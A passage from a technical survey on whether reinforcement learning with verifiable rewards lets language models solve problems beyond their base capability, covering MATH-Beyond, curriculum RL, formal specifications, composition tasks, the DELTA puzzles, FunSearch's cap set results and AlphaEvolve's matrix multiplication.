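Many base models solve nearly all the problems in ordinary mathematics benchmarks when given 1,024 attempts, which leaves few new problems for training to reach. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from problems that such models fail. They started with 53,682 problems from two training datasets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, and kept only questions with whole-number answers, since automatic checkers make mistakes on other kinds. For example, when a question has two valid answers, a checker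 may read only one.

They then dropped every problem that a distilled 7B model solved within 16 attempts, and kept a random portion of the rest. To remove problems with wrong answer keys, they kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5 mini, two stronger OpenAI models, reproduced the stored answer within two attempts. Removing duplicates of standard test questions left 184 problems. They gave 21 open models of up to 8B parameters 1,024 attempts at each one. There were 181 problems that at least one model never solved, and 41 that none of the 11 models they classed as base models solved.

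These are school competition problems, and most are not especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their difficulty on a scale meant to match human judgement, and the median rating was 4 out of 10.

For each trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the percentage of its starting model's failed problems that the trained model solved within 1,024 attempts. The last column below gives these percentages as numbers of problems.

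| Starting model | Further training | Failed by the starting model | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | DeepScaleR (RL) | 115 | 6 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | ProRL, first version | 115 | 9 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | ProRL, second version | 115 | 11 |
| R1-distilled 7B | Skywork-OR1 (RL) | 99 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | distillation | 112 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | distillation | 116 | 77 |

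As in Wu and colleagues' counts, some of these gains may be luck. A model with a success rate of 0.0005 on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024, so solving 6 or even 11 of the 115 problems is weak evidence that training reached new ones. The DeepScaleR result is also weak because the model's developers trained it on the collection of the same name, one of the benchmark's two sources, so its training may have included some of these problems.

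Skywork-OR1 did better, with 21 of 99. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this is because its developers sampled at a higher temperature and adjusted the training to keep its output varied. That may be right, but Skywork-OR1 also started from a larger model than the other three, and the table cannot separate the two explanations.

The distilled models solved well over half of the problems their base models had failed. Their training differed from RL in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the results show that models of this size can learn to solve such problems. RL alone seldom produces the solutions it would need to reward.

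### Getting a signal from problems that always fail

A small amount of distillation might supply those first solutions and leave the rest to RL. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in three rounds of three steps each.

A round begins with a search for the limit of what the model can solve. The program samples 256 answers to each training problem, repeats this with two other random seeds, and records how many attempts the model needs before its first right answer. Problems that take between 33 and 256 attempts count as "Frontier", and those with no right answer in 256 count as "Beyond". A teacher model then writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups in each round. The teacher is told to check its work halfway through, consider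 an alternative method, and check the argument again at the end. The model learns to imitate these solutions by ordinary supervised training.

The last step is standard GRPO. Cai and colleagues choose a difficulty range that includes hard problems and enough solvable ones to keep the rewards from all being zero. The model then goes back to the first step, so the next round can focus on problems it still cannot solve.

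Such a small number of worked solutions can matter because RL needs only an occasional success to get started. Suppose imitation raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%. A group of eight attempts then has a 7.7% chance of containing a right answer, up from 0.08%.

Averaged over five starting models and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500), the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models left a combined total of 538 problems unsolved. After training with the method, the models could solve 226 of these, but they must also have lost 38 that they could solve before, because 350 were unsolved in total. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas losses outnumbered gains in every pair of models that Wu and colleagues counted.

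These gains may be overstated. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper counts 86 problems unsolved at the start, but its own pass@256 scores imply 53. Without that model, gains still outnumber losses by 173 to 33. The low scores of some starting models are a bigger concern. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, although DeepSeek had reported 86% for it on a single attempt. The test set-up may have cut off its long answers. If so, training could have raised the scores by teaching models to finish sooner, without teaching them any new mathematics.

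It is also unclear how much of the gain came from RL. Cai and colleagues compare their full method with the starting model and with plain RLVR, but not with a model that received only the teacher's solutions. On one model, Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24 points, slightly more than the full method did. The later rounds also did less for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than the design suggests. The number of training problems it failed in all 256 attempts fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose to 43 and 45. For Qwen3-8B, the number kept falling, from 88 to 71, 58 and 48.

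### A gain in writing formal specifications

The clearest separation at large k comes from writing program specifications in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Before anyone can prove in Lean that a program is correct, someone has to write a specification, which defines what "correct" means. For a sorting program, it might require that the output be in order and contain exactly the items in the input. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to write such specifications from plain-English descriptions of programming problems.

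The difficulty was finding a reward that takes little compute. A specification defines which outputs are correct but not how to compute them, so Lean cannot always run it on an example. Wang and colleagues therefore pair each specification with a second version that Lean can run. They use test cases to check whether this version accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. They also use language models to judge whether the specification matches the problem without just restating an algorithm.

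Training began with supervised learning on 19,492 examples, produced with help from larger models, and continued with RL on 8,579 further problems. With 256 attempts per problem, an RL-trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred million times.

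RL started from the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, the original 9B model solved only 0.7% of the test problems in four attempts, so much of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuned model had already seen thousands of examples in the right format, learning the format is a less likely explanation for the 33 problems than for ProRL's puzzles. But the RL stage also added new training problems, and supervised training on good solutions to those problems might have produced a similar gain.

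The language models used as judges may accept some wrong outputs, especially over 256 attempts. Wang and colleagues checked one source of error by proof and found that the two versions of the specification agreed in 99.2% of the accepted outputs. Both versions can still misread the problem in the same way. Expert reviewers found such misreadings in 9 of the 300 test problems and corrected them.

### Composing known functions

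Formal specifications are presumably rare in pretraining text, which may be why RL added more there than on AIME. Nobody can check this for a model whose training text is unknown, so other researchers have invented tasks that let them know what the model has learned before RL begins.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that turn one string of letters into another. For example, f might reverse a string and g might move its first letter to the end. Applying f and then g to "plane" gives "enalp" and then "nalpe". The opposite order gives "lanep" and then "penal". A model may know both functions and still get the combination wrong because it guesses the final string without working out the intermediate one.

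Training could fix this much as in the earlier example of a five-step problem, except that the weak point here is passing results between steps. Suppose the model applies a single function correctly 95% of the time, but correctly passes the result to the next function only 2% of the time. It then solves two-function problems in about 1.8% of its attempts (0.95² × 0.02). A group of eight answers contains a correct one about 14% of the time, which is often enough for RL to work. A five-function problem requires passing on four results, so the success rate is only about one in 8 million (0.95⁵ × 0.02⁴).

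Suppose that RL on the two-function problems makes the handover almost certain. The success rate would then rise to 90% with two functions and to 77% with five. On two functions, this is sharpening, because the starting model would almost certainly have found a right answer within 256 attempts. On five functions, the model reaches new problems, even though its training included none of that length. Whether RL "only sharpens" can therefore depend on which problems the researcher tests.

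Yuan and colleagues' results follow this pattern. After RL on combinations of functions, the model could solve combinations it had not seen, including ones with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had neither effect. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues add that RL on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

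*Select and Improve* (2026) tested a similar idea with chains of small algebra problems, in which each result feeds into the next, and reached a different conclusion. RL on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements when the supervised training had included some two-part chains. It brought none when the supervised training had included only separate problems, although the model had all the skills it needed.

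The two findings are compatible if RL works only when the model sometimes produces a complete chain. A language model trained on a lot of ordinary text has probably seen many cases of one result feeding into another, and may occasionally do the same with strings. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) supports this reading with experiments on three small language models. Models that reliably carried out each step still failed to improve under RL if they never sampled a full solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of combining steps was enough for them to start improving.

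The same effect appears in larger models and more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of questions so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three questions, an 8B model trained on these pairs answered correctly 74% of the time, while one trained on the original questions did so 46% of the time. For a 30B model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Because these are average success rates, they show greater reliability on longer chains but don't establish whether the models can solve problems they couldn't solve before.

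How the steps fit together matters as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8 can make 24 as (8 − 2) × (7 − 3) or as 2 × (8 + (7 − 3)). Both use three operations, but the first splits into two equal halves and the second nests each step inside the next. Under RL, models learned the balanced kind first and stayed unreliable on expressions with most of the nesting on the right. However, they generalised to more numbers and to shapes of expression not seen in training.

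### Partial credit on invented puzzles

Sun and colleagues tested a harder case, a family of problems that the starting model never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot along different routes depending on what is on the tape. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen a solution during pretraining.

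One family of puzzles asks for a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. A 4B Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about one in 4,000. Training with plain GRPO made no progress. Each training step generated 768 programs, so even at that upper limit a correct one would have appeared only once every five or six steps.

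Sun and colleagues got past this by temporarily giving partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Partial credit alone stopped helping after about 100 steps, when almost no program was fully correct. A program can earn partial credit without solving the puzzle, since a factory that accepts every robot passes every test in which acceptance is the right result. But partial credit did get the model to produce complete solutions occasionally, and they then switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

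The model generated about 345,000 programs during the long flat stretch, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have given it several hundred correct ones to learn from. A researcher who stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that RL could not teach this task.

The same recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but no program passed every test. Training on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only some kinds worked. Practice recognising patterns of colours prepared the model for the target family, while practice reading the colours as binary numbers did not, though it was about as difficult. Prakash and Buvanesh's success with easier examples on graph search may likewise have depended on how closely those examples resembled the target.

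Another part of DELTA asks for programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving container. After training on six separate features, such as gravity or a rotating box, the model solved 60% to 70% of the problems that combined certain pairs of them, up from almost none. This result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model did not learn to combine functions by practising them one at a time. It also differs from *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same research group, in which models mastered mathematical skills separately but usually failed when a problem required two together. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can often just include both pieces. In mathematics, the solver may have to work out how one method changes the use of the other.

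### Controlling everything the model has read

Even in these experiments, the starting models had been trained on a large and mostly unknown body of text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025; not the Yang Yue who led the Tsinghua study) removed that uncertainty by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on generated arithmetic stories. A program chooses how the quantities depend on one another, then turns them into a story about, say, animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final number are right, so a lucky guess at the final number doesn't count, as it can when measuring pass@k on AIME.

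Zhang and colleagues trained their main model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, it could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on different ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, whichever range they used for training. Yue and colleagues had found the same result on ordinary benchmarks. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range and on the longer problems, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains.

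Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the debate have been testing different kinds of problem. Standard mathematics and programming questions resemble much of what a base model has read, so RL has little to add at large k. This plausibly explains the overall pattern, but their longest problems use the same arithmetic operations as their shortest ones. The experiment therefore shows that RL can extend a known procedure, but does not test whether it can find a different one.

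A further experiment varied how much of the pretraining text covered a second setting, which used the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. The text included only the simplest problems in this setting, with two operations each. When these problems made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. One percent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, so RL still required substantial pretraining on the new setting.

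Zhang and colleagues also tried mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model does ordinary next-token training on material closer to the RL problems. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest problems. It may therefore be better to use some of the computation that goes into RL for mid-training instead.

### When reach grew, and when it did not

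Qu proposes predicting these outcomes from how often the starting model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts and how well it performs each step when someone sets the step up for it. If both are high, RL should mostly make the model more reliable. If the model can do the steps but seldom completes a solution, RL can help it solve new problems once something makes complete solutions appear. If it cannot do the steps either, it probably needs more supervised training first.

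Most of the evidence fits this scheme. The string functions, the longer arithmetic stories and the combined ball simulations all needed skills that the model had or could easily learn. Models could reach their first complete solutions because of partial credit in DELTA, a teacher's worked solutions in Cai and colleagues' method, and problems of intermediate difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The length of training also mattered, since the model in DELTA scored near zero for hundreds of steps before it improved. Models trained by more ordinary RL had few of these advantages on MATH-Beyond, and they gained little. The scheme is harder to apply to real mathematics, because there are many ways to divide a proof into steps, and a model may fail for lack of a step that nobody thought to test.

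RL did little to help models solve problems that called for a different kind of idea. Sun and colleagues tested this with starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever, a pattern that a good solution would exploit. The model's success rate on these problems stayed near zero after RL. *OMEGA* reports similar results for mathematics problems that require a new strategy. Even the success on Manufactoria did not require a new concept. The factory has to keep track of how much of the colour sequence has appeared so far, and computer scientists have used finite-state machines to solve problems of this type for decades.

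People already knew the answers to all the problems in these experiments, or had programs that could compute them. A few lines of code can turn "plane" into "nalpe", a physics engine supplied the correct path of the ball, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues excluded any problem that their two stronger models could not answer. The experiments show that RLVR can take a model beyond what it could do before, and under some conditions far beyond. They were not designed to produce new results in mathematics, and they did not. An open problem has no stored answer, so the verifier has to identify a good solution that nobody has seen before.

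## FunSearch and constructions from a model that was never retrained

For some open problems, a program can verify that a result beats the previous record even if nobody knows the best possible answer. If the task is to build the largest object that obeys certain rules, the program can check the rules, measure the object and compare it with the previous best. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system that uses this kind of check on objects built by short programs that a language model writes. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, but it also included Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and an expert on the cap set problem, their main test case.

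In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) claimed the first discoveries on open mathematical problems using large language models. The published paper claims only that such discoveries are possible. Nobody retrained the model, so FunSearch shows what a fixed model can contribute to a discovery.

### Cap sets

Each of the nine points in a three-by-three grid has two coordinates, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. So 00, 01 and 02 form a line, and so do 01, 12 and 20, because lines wrap around the edges of the grid. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line.

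The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of size four. A cap set in this grid cannot have five points. Each row is a line, so it can hold at most two of the five, and the rows must therefore hold two, two and one. If P is the point alone in its row, three other lines pass through P and cover all six points in the other two rows. The other four chosen points lie on these three lines, so one of the lines must contain two of them. That line also contains P, so it has three chosen points, which a cap set does not allow.

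The same definition works with more coordinates. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of candidate sets at around 3^1600, far too many to check. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension 6.

| Dimension | Best known before FunSearch | Found by FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 112 | 112 |
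| 7 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 496 | 512 |

Some large cap sets are easy to build. The vectors that contain only 0s and 1s always form one, which has 256 vectors in dimension 8. Adding an eighth coordinate of 0 or 1 to each vector in the 236-vector set gives a cap set of 472. The earlier record of 496 required combining smaller cap sets in a more complicated way.

### How the search works

FunSearch is an evolutionary program search in which a language model rewrites programs, a verifier scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. For the cap set problem, people first write a verifier that checks that a set of vectors contains no line and returns the set's size. They also write a skeleton, a program that is complete except for one function, which gives every vector a priority. The skeleton goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adds to the set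 each one that does not complete a line.

The first version of the function gives every vector a priority of zero. The skeleton then goes through the vectors in dictionary order and keeps exactly those that contain no 2, because a vector with 2s always completes a line with two earlier vectors, one with 0s in place of the 2s and one with 1s. This gives 4 vectors in dimension 2, which is the maximum, but 8 in dimension 3, one short of the maximum, and 256 in dimension 8. Any improvement has to come from a better priority function.

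Codey, a Google model fine-tuned on code, writes the new functions. Its prompt contains two earlier versions of the priority function, the lower-scoring one first, and the opening line of a third version, which Codey completes. FunSearch runs each new function inside the skeleton. It discards functions that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set, and stores the others in a database with their scores.

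The database consists of ten separate populations, called islands. Each prompt uses functions from one island, and the new functions go back to that island. Within an island, FunSearch groups functions with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to

exp(score / T)

where T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then resets. Within a group, it favours shorter programs. If the score is the size of a single cap set, one extra vector makes a group at least 22,000 times as likely to be picked. An island therefore builds almost entirely on its best functions, and it can easily get stuck. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest, and restarts each from the best function on one of the surviving islands.

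### The new results

In dimension 8, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search 140 times, and four of the runs found a cap set of 512 vectors. Ten runs would have had only about a one in four chance of finding this record. The paper says its results took about a million samples. If each of the 140 runs drew that many, each success took about 35 million samples on average, compared with the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed.

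FunSearch raised the lower bound for the cap set problem in dimension 8 but did not solve the problem, because nobody has shown that a cap set of 513 vectors is impossible. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) incorrectly describes the problem as solved by FunSearch.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, the capacity C is the smallest number that c_n^(1/n) never exceeds. A cap set of size s in dimension n therefore shows that C is at least s^(1/n). The new set in dimension 8 gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which does not improve on the 2.196 from the 112 vectors known in dimension 6.

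Better bounds come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set of type (n, w) consists of vectors of length n. Each vector has exactly w non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in the same set of positions. For any three vectors, some coordinate must contain either 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a non-zero value. A full-size set of type (12, 7) has 792 vectors, one for each way to choose 7 positions out of 12.

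FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and later searches raised it to 2.2194 and then 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756, which Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had proved earlier. These results were much easier to reproduce than the record in dimension 8, since all 15 runs on admissible sets beat the old bound.

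The team also applied FunSearch to online bin packing, where a program must put each item into a bin before seeing the next one and use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the bin with the least free space that can still hold it. Suppose items range in size from 20 to 100, two bins have 60 and 90 units free, and an item of size 42 arrives. Best fit puts it in the bin with 60 units free, which leaves a gap of 18, too small for any item. FunSearch's rules tend to use the tightest bin only when the item would nearly fill it, so they would probably choose the other bin here.

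On 5,000 items from one standard simulated distribution, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more. With 100,000 items, the figures were 3.79% and 0.03%. The comparison favours FunSearch because it developed its rule on items from the same distribution, while best fit is a general rule. Researchers had used evolutionary methods to find bin-packing rules since at least 2006, but they had to specify the rules' building blocks by hand.

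### Discovery with fixed weights

Codey's weights stayed the same throughout each search, while its prompt changed. FunSearch's selection rule has the same exponential form as the formula for an ideal RLVR-trained model, but it is used to choose which programs the model sees next, not to change the weights.

This can make an extremely unlikely program easy to find. Suppose a winning function is ten improvements away from the starting one, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the next improvement when the prompt contains the previous one. Without feedback, the chance of writing all ten is 10^−30. If the verifier detects each improvement and FunSearch keeps it, the search needs about 1,000 samples per improvement, or 10,000 in total.

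Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a sceptical review of FunSearch, describes a successful search for a full admissible set of type (15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors. The starting function fell 1,161 vectors short. The best function was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548 calls. It found the full set after 1,732,100 calls.

On the same task, Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. The full version found the complete set in two of five runs. With one earlier function in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded in one of five. It never succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or when the model was given the original prompt throughout. Five runs are too few to compare success rates. If two equally good methods had two successes between them, both would go to the full version 22% of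 the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and it fell most without the skeleton or with the original prompt throughout.

The test with the original prompt is close to a pass@k test. The model sampled around 2.5 million programs per run without building on earlier ones, and never found the full set. With evolving prompts, the same model found it within a similar number of samples, with no change to its weights. So measuring what a model can find from a fixed prompt, as most studies of RLVR do, can greatly underestimate what it can help to discover.

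The model's pretraining still mattered. When the team replaced Codey with random edits to the code, the search remained at least 240 vectors short even after more than 50 million programs. This version needed a lot of manual tuning, though it did better than the team expected. On the smaller (12, 7) problem, 1,024 copies of a conventional solver ran in parallel for at least 50 hours without finding a full set, even with extra constraints devised by a mathematician.

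StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, did slightly worse than Codey. It never found the full set, but it found sets large enough to beat the previous bound on the capacity. Google has not published every detail of Codey's training, but StarCoder's developers trained their model only to predict code and related text, so hidden reinforcement learning in Codey cannot fully explain FunSearch's results.

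FunSearch shows that a language model trained on human text, without RLVR, can contribute to results that people did not already have. So when a model trained with RLVR contributes to a discovery, that alone is not evidence that the training helped, although people often argue that it is.

FunSearch leaves open whether RLVR would have helped. A trained model might have found the 512 vectors in most runs instead of 4 out of 140, or found 520. The team did not try reinforcement learning on the functions. Alhussein Fawzi, one of the project's leaders, told Davis that they had first used it to search for the constructions directly, and that it did not scale to large problems.

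### How much the skeleton contributed

The main objection to crediting the model is that people did the difficult thinking when they wrote the skeleton. Davis points out that the prompt omits the greedy algorithm and the scoring function. In his view, the model has no information about the problem and only produces variations on two pieces of code. His claim is slightly too strong, because the prompt includes a one-line description that mentions cap sets. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with him. They believe the model makes little use of the context and describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

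The FunSearch team argues that supplying the skeleton lets the model write only the part that people usually find hardest to devise, and keeps it from introducing mistakes by rewriting familiar code. Davis disagrees, replying that a good new skeleton is much harder to invent than a good priority function, which is why the model could not be trusted to write one. He was also surprised that the team used such a simple greedy algorithm.

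The skeleton's simplicity supports the team's account of the record in dimension 8. The skeleton contains the rules of the problem and a standard way to build a set, but nothing about what large cap sets look like. It produces only 256 vectors with the starting priority function, and changes to that function raised the total to 512. The team also let the function take account of the vectors already chosen, but this did not improve the results.

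The objection is much stronger for the best capacity bounds, because their skeleton searched only for admissible sets with a symmetry that the researchers had noticed in an earlier result and written into the code. In the test without a skeleton, the model had to list the candidate vectors in order, but another program still greedily built a symmetric set from the list, so this help remained. The test therefore shows that the model can write a priority function more easily than an ordered list, but it doesn't measure how much the human ideas contributed.

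People also chose the problems, and for the capacity they chose a method that mathematicians had developed over decades. FunSearch needs a score that reflects small improvements, which limits the choice of problems. The team considered theorem proving unsuitable because a proof usually either works or fails. The paper mentions no failed attempts on other problems, and Davis asks whether there were any.

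### Reading the winning programs

Because FunSearch produces code, the researchers could look for the idea behind a record. The program for the 512-vector set compares certain entries near the start of a vector with entries near its end. When the researchers examined the set in the order the program built it, they saw that the first 128 vectors contained no zeros. Dimension 8 has 256 such vectors, so they wanted to know what distinguished the chosen half.

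Romera-Paredes and colleagues counted how many of three pairs of entries match in each vector. They found that, of the vectors without zeros, the set contains exactly those with at least two matches. They called these matches reflections and used them to describe the rest of the set, so they could build the set without the priority function. The construction resembles the Hill cap, the 112-vector set in dimension 6 that Raymond Hill published in 1973. The new record therefore seems to extend a known kind of construction. We cannot tell from the resemblance whether the model had learned about the Hill cap from its training text or whether large cap sets tend to have this structure.

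The program for the admissible set of type (12, 7) treats the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group does not change a vector's priority. To make this pattern clearer, the team ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for each high-priority vector left out of the set. They then checked that the set itself had the symmetry. Fewer than 1% of full sets of this type have it, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one.

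The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist, defined them formally, and rewrote the skeleton to search only for them. This made the search space much smaller and produced most of the improvement in the capacity bound, since 0.0018 of the total gain of 0.0022 came after they noticed the symmetry.

Davis considers this the most interesting part of the project, and gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. That probably undervalues the program, without which the team might never have looked for the symmetry. But the program only assigned priorities to vectors of length 12. People recognised the pattern, defined it and guessed that it would work in higher dimensions. The symmetry of these sets was a new fact, but mathematicians have long used symmetry to make large searches manageable, so this is weak evidence that FunSearch produced a new concept.

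The scores could not settle this, because they measured only the size of each set. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about FunSearch's successors, whose scores can rise because of a new algorithm, better-tuned constants or a different combination of ideas the model already had.

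## AlphaEvolve, what it improved and what did the improving

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. It uses the same evolutionary loop, but the models are much stronger and can change much more of each program. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes using both Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which makes fewer but better suggestions.

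FunSearch had beaten an earlier bound even with a model trained only to predict code and related text. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, which Google also trains with reinforcement learning, and that training may have contributed to its discoveries. The AlphaEvolve white paper does not report how much of the reinforcement learning used checkable rewards. AlphaEvolve, like FunSearch, keeps the models' weights fixed while it works on a problem.

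### Editing whole programs

AlphaEvolve can edit a file of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch changed a single Python function of at most about 20 lines. The user writes a first version of the program, marks the parts that the model may change, and supplies a verifier that returns one or more scores. Each prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, and the user can add equations, advice or research papers. The model outputs edits, each with a passage to find and the text to replace it.

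Using several scores often improved the results even when only one mattered. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples to build on. The model also writes extra instructions for its own prompts, which evolve in a second database much as the programs do.

FunSearch used millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. It can therefore use around 100 hours of computing time to test one program, whereas FunSearch needed tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve first runs the tests that need less computing time, to eliminate weak programs.

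FunSearch's cap set programs built a set directly, but for most of its mathematical problems AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a good object. Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to Gemini can start a fast search through millions of candidates. This makes the system more powerful, but it also means ordinary computation does much of the searching.

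Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by changing one at a time and running each version three times. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they removed evolution, removed background information from the prompt, stopped evolving the prompts, let the model edit only one function, or replaced the mixture of models with a single small one. They tried only the first two changes on a sphere-packing problem, and both made results worse there too. In the version without evolution, the model received the original program every time, as in the similar test of FunSearch.

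The white paper calls the small model a "base" model, meaning that the system is built on it, not that it has had no reinforcement learning. None of the tests compared Gemini with a version from before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much that training contributed.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can multiply 4×4 matrices by treating each one as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks. That takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 multiplications.

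Saving one multiplication out of 49 is a gain of only 2%, but the gain grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two square matrices with 4^k rows takes 49^k multiplications by Strassen's method and 48^k by the new one. For 4,096 rows (k = 6), the count falls from 13.8 billion to 12.2 billion, or by almost 12%. The number of multiplications for n rows grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Theorists have methods with exponents below 2.38, although these would save work only on impossibly large matrices. In practice, additions and memory access also take time, so fewer multiplications need not make a program faster.

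To search for such a method, Novikov and colleagues treat it as a table of numbers. Each multiplication has the form

m = (weighted sum of the entries of A) × (weighted sum of the entries of B)

and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. For 4×4 matrices, every multiplication involves 16 weights for A, 16 for B and 16 for the answer. A method with 48 multiplications is therefore a table of 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 4,096 equations exactly.

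AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error in these equations. The verifier rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so small numerical errors could not pass as a solution. It gave better scores to programs that needed fewer multiplications or succeeded from more of the random starts. Over 15 rounds of edits, Gemini changed the optimiser, added random noise in several places, and penalised weights that were far from whole or half numbers. The improved search program, rather than Gemini itself, found the 48 multiplications.

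Novikov and colleagues ran this search for 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known number of multiplications for 14 of them, matched it for 38 and fell short on two. Each improvement saved between one and three multiplications. For some sizes the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the initial program, but the search that found the 4×4 result started from a simple one.

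#### Who was first

The white paper calls the 4×4 result the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Critics pointed to older methods that need no more than 48 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968, based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each product x₁x₂ depends only on one row of the first matrix, and each product y₁y₂ only on one column of the second, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them. 4×4 matrices have 8 of each. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs two more multiplications, for a total of 8 + 8 + 32 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

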